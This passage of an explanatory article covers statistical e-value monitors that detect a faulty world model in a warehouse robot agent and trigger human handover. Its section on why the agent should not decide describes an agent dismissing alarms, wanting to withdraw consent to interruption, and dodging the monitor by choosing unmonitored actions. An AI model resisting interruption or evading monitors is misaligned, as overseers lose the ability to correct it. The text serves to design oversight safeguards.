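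With a prior of 1%, wealth has to reach 99 before a fault is as likely as not, and about 1,900 before it is 95% likely. If one robot in five is faulty, a wealth of 20 already makes a fault 83% likely. The prior should come from experience with similar robots, and it may be much higher in a warehouse that differs from the one where the engineers made their measurements.

After an alarm, a 17% probability that the model is wrong can still justify deferring. If the only choice is between stopping and carrying on, stopping is better when a wrong model would do more than about five times as much harm as an unnecessary interruption. The operator may have less disruptive options, such as running the robot slowly while collecting another 50 outcomes.

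### Does the error matter, and is the fallback safer?

The third premise can fail even when the model is certainly wrong. In one of Cao and colleagues' simulated systems, an added disturbance invalidated the certificate and 47% of runs raised an alarm, yet none left the safe region. If a model predicts that a robot will succeed 95% of the time and it succeeds 99% of the time, the model is wrong, but the operator has no reason to stop the robot.

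There is some reason, though, to expect that the errors a monitor finds will matter. In their survey *Towards Safe World Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note that a planner can favour actions whose outcomes its model predicts too optimistically. The agent takes these actions, so the monitor can test the predictions about them. But the absence of an alarm does not prove that the agent is safe. The survey also warns that accurate predictions do not make an agent safe, because a model may capture everything that affects the agent's reward and still omit a fact needed to choose between safe and unsafe actions.

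The operator can strengthen the third premise by testing the lowest success rate at which the robot's plan still works, instead of the model's exact forecast.

The fourth premise depends entirely on the fallback. Stopping the robot arm was clearly safer because a locked arm stays inside its workspace, but stopping a drone's motors in flight would not be. A human who takes over without warning may know less about the situation than the agent does, and one who relies on the same forecasts inherits the same error. An automatic response can also add to the harm, as the reset did when it amplified a forecasting error.

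Stopping the arm also does not complete its task. In the faulty runs with the impatient threshold, the arm completed its task 6.7% of the time without the stop and 5.6% with it. After Cao and colleagues used the collected runs to correct the policy's commands, the arm completed its task in 56% of runs and left the workspace in under 1%. The operator should test the fallback as carefully as the monitor, including what happens after a false alarm.

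### Why the agent should not decide

An agent that is certain of its model will dismiss the alarm, because under Bayes' rule no evidence can change a probability of 1. The agent accepts that a wealth of 20 is unusual, but its model allows for unusual events, so it concludes that it has had bad luck. Its forecast for the next parcel is still 95%, so it expects an interruption to have only drawbacks. An agent that is nearly certain reasons in much the same way. If it gives the fault a prior probability of one in a billion, an alarm at 20 raises this to one in 50 million.

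Before deployment, the same agent would have little objection to the rule. By its own model, the chance of an alarm is at most 5%, so its expected loss is at most a twentieth of the loss from one interruption. That chance can rise as evidence against the model accumulates. When wealth stands at 10, the chance under the model of reaching 20, where interruption is certain, is up to 50%. If the agent could withdraw its consent, it would therefore have the most reason to do so when the evidence against its model is strongest.

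The rule has to apply whatever the agent believes, so separate software should keep the log, compute the wealth and carry out the handover, and the agent should be unable to change any of it. An agent that plans around the monitor could also avoid alarms by choosing actions whose outcomes the monitor does not bet on. This may be welcome if the agent is avoiding risky parcels, but the operator should check which situations no longer appear in the log.

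An agent with realistic doubts about its model could in principle weigh the alarm correctly, but only if its prior includes something close to the actual fault. Cohen and Hutter's agent needs the same assumption.

### Choosing α from the costs

The usual 5% has no special status. Let π be the prior probability of a fault, C the cost of an unnecessary interruption, and h the extra cost per attempt while a fault lasts. If the model is either right throughout or wrong from the start, the expected cost is about

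(1 − π) × α × C + π × h × log(1/α) / KL.

The first term falls as α gets smaller and the second rises. Setting the derivative with respect to α to zero gives

α = π h / ((1 − π) × C × KL).

For a robot at 0.85, h is 0.1 dropped parcels per attempt and the KL divergence is 0.070. If the prior probability of a fault is 1% and an interruption is as harmful as ten dropped parcels, the best α is about 0.0014, which gives a threshold of roughly 700. When the test reaches that threshold, a fault is about 88% likely. If one robot in five is faulty, the best α is 0.036, close to the conventional value.

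If one drop is as bad as 100 interruptions, the formula for a 1% prior gives an α above 1. Waiting for evidence then risks too much harm, so the robot should not run unsupervised at all.

The calculation assumes that every attempt is equally dangerous. In a run of fixed length, the operator can vary the threshold over time, as Cao and colleagues do. Their patient threshold suits a drone that wobbles harmlessly after take-off, and their impatient one suits a car approaching a pedestrian crossing. The bets also have to suit the threshold. Polson and colleagues warn that a valid e-process can have no power if the boundary is badly chosen. For example, a 5% test written as an e-value of either 20 or 0 can never reach a threshold of 700.

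### When to reset

After investigating an alarm, the operator has to decide whether to reset the test's wealth. If the engineers have replaced or retrained the model, the wealth should go back to 1, because the new model is a new null hypothesis and the old evidence counts against forecasts that the agent no longer makes.

If a review finds nothing wrong and the same model is restarted, resetting the monitor creates another chance of a false alarm. With α = 0.05 at each start, the probability of at least one false alarm is bounded only by 5% times the number of starts. The same applies when the monitor resets between episodes. Cao and colleagues reset wealth at the start of each run, which is reasonable if every run is a separate job with its own tolerance for interruptions.

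To limit false alarms over all episodes together, they suggest dividing α among the episodes. For instance, the first could get α/2, the second α/4 and so on, which gives thresholds of 40, 80, 160 and so on. By the tenth episode the threshold is 20,480, and a fall to 0.85 takes about 99 more attempts to detect than with a threshold of 20.

Resetting the monitor's wealth to a lower value between alarms never increases the risk of a false alarm, but it discards evidence. An operator who resets whenever wealth reaches 15, hoping the trouble will pass, may never see an alarm from a faulty robot. Raising wealth back to 1, as CUSUM does, gives up the limit on false alarms over the robot's lifetime. Giacobbe and colleagues' monitor keeps that limit by reserving part of its starting wealth for later bets. In their experiments, it started new bets every 256 observations.
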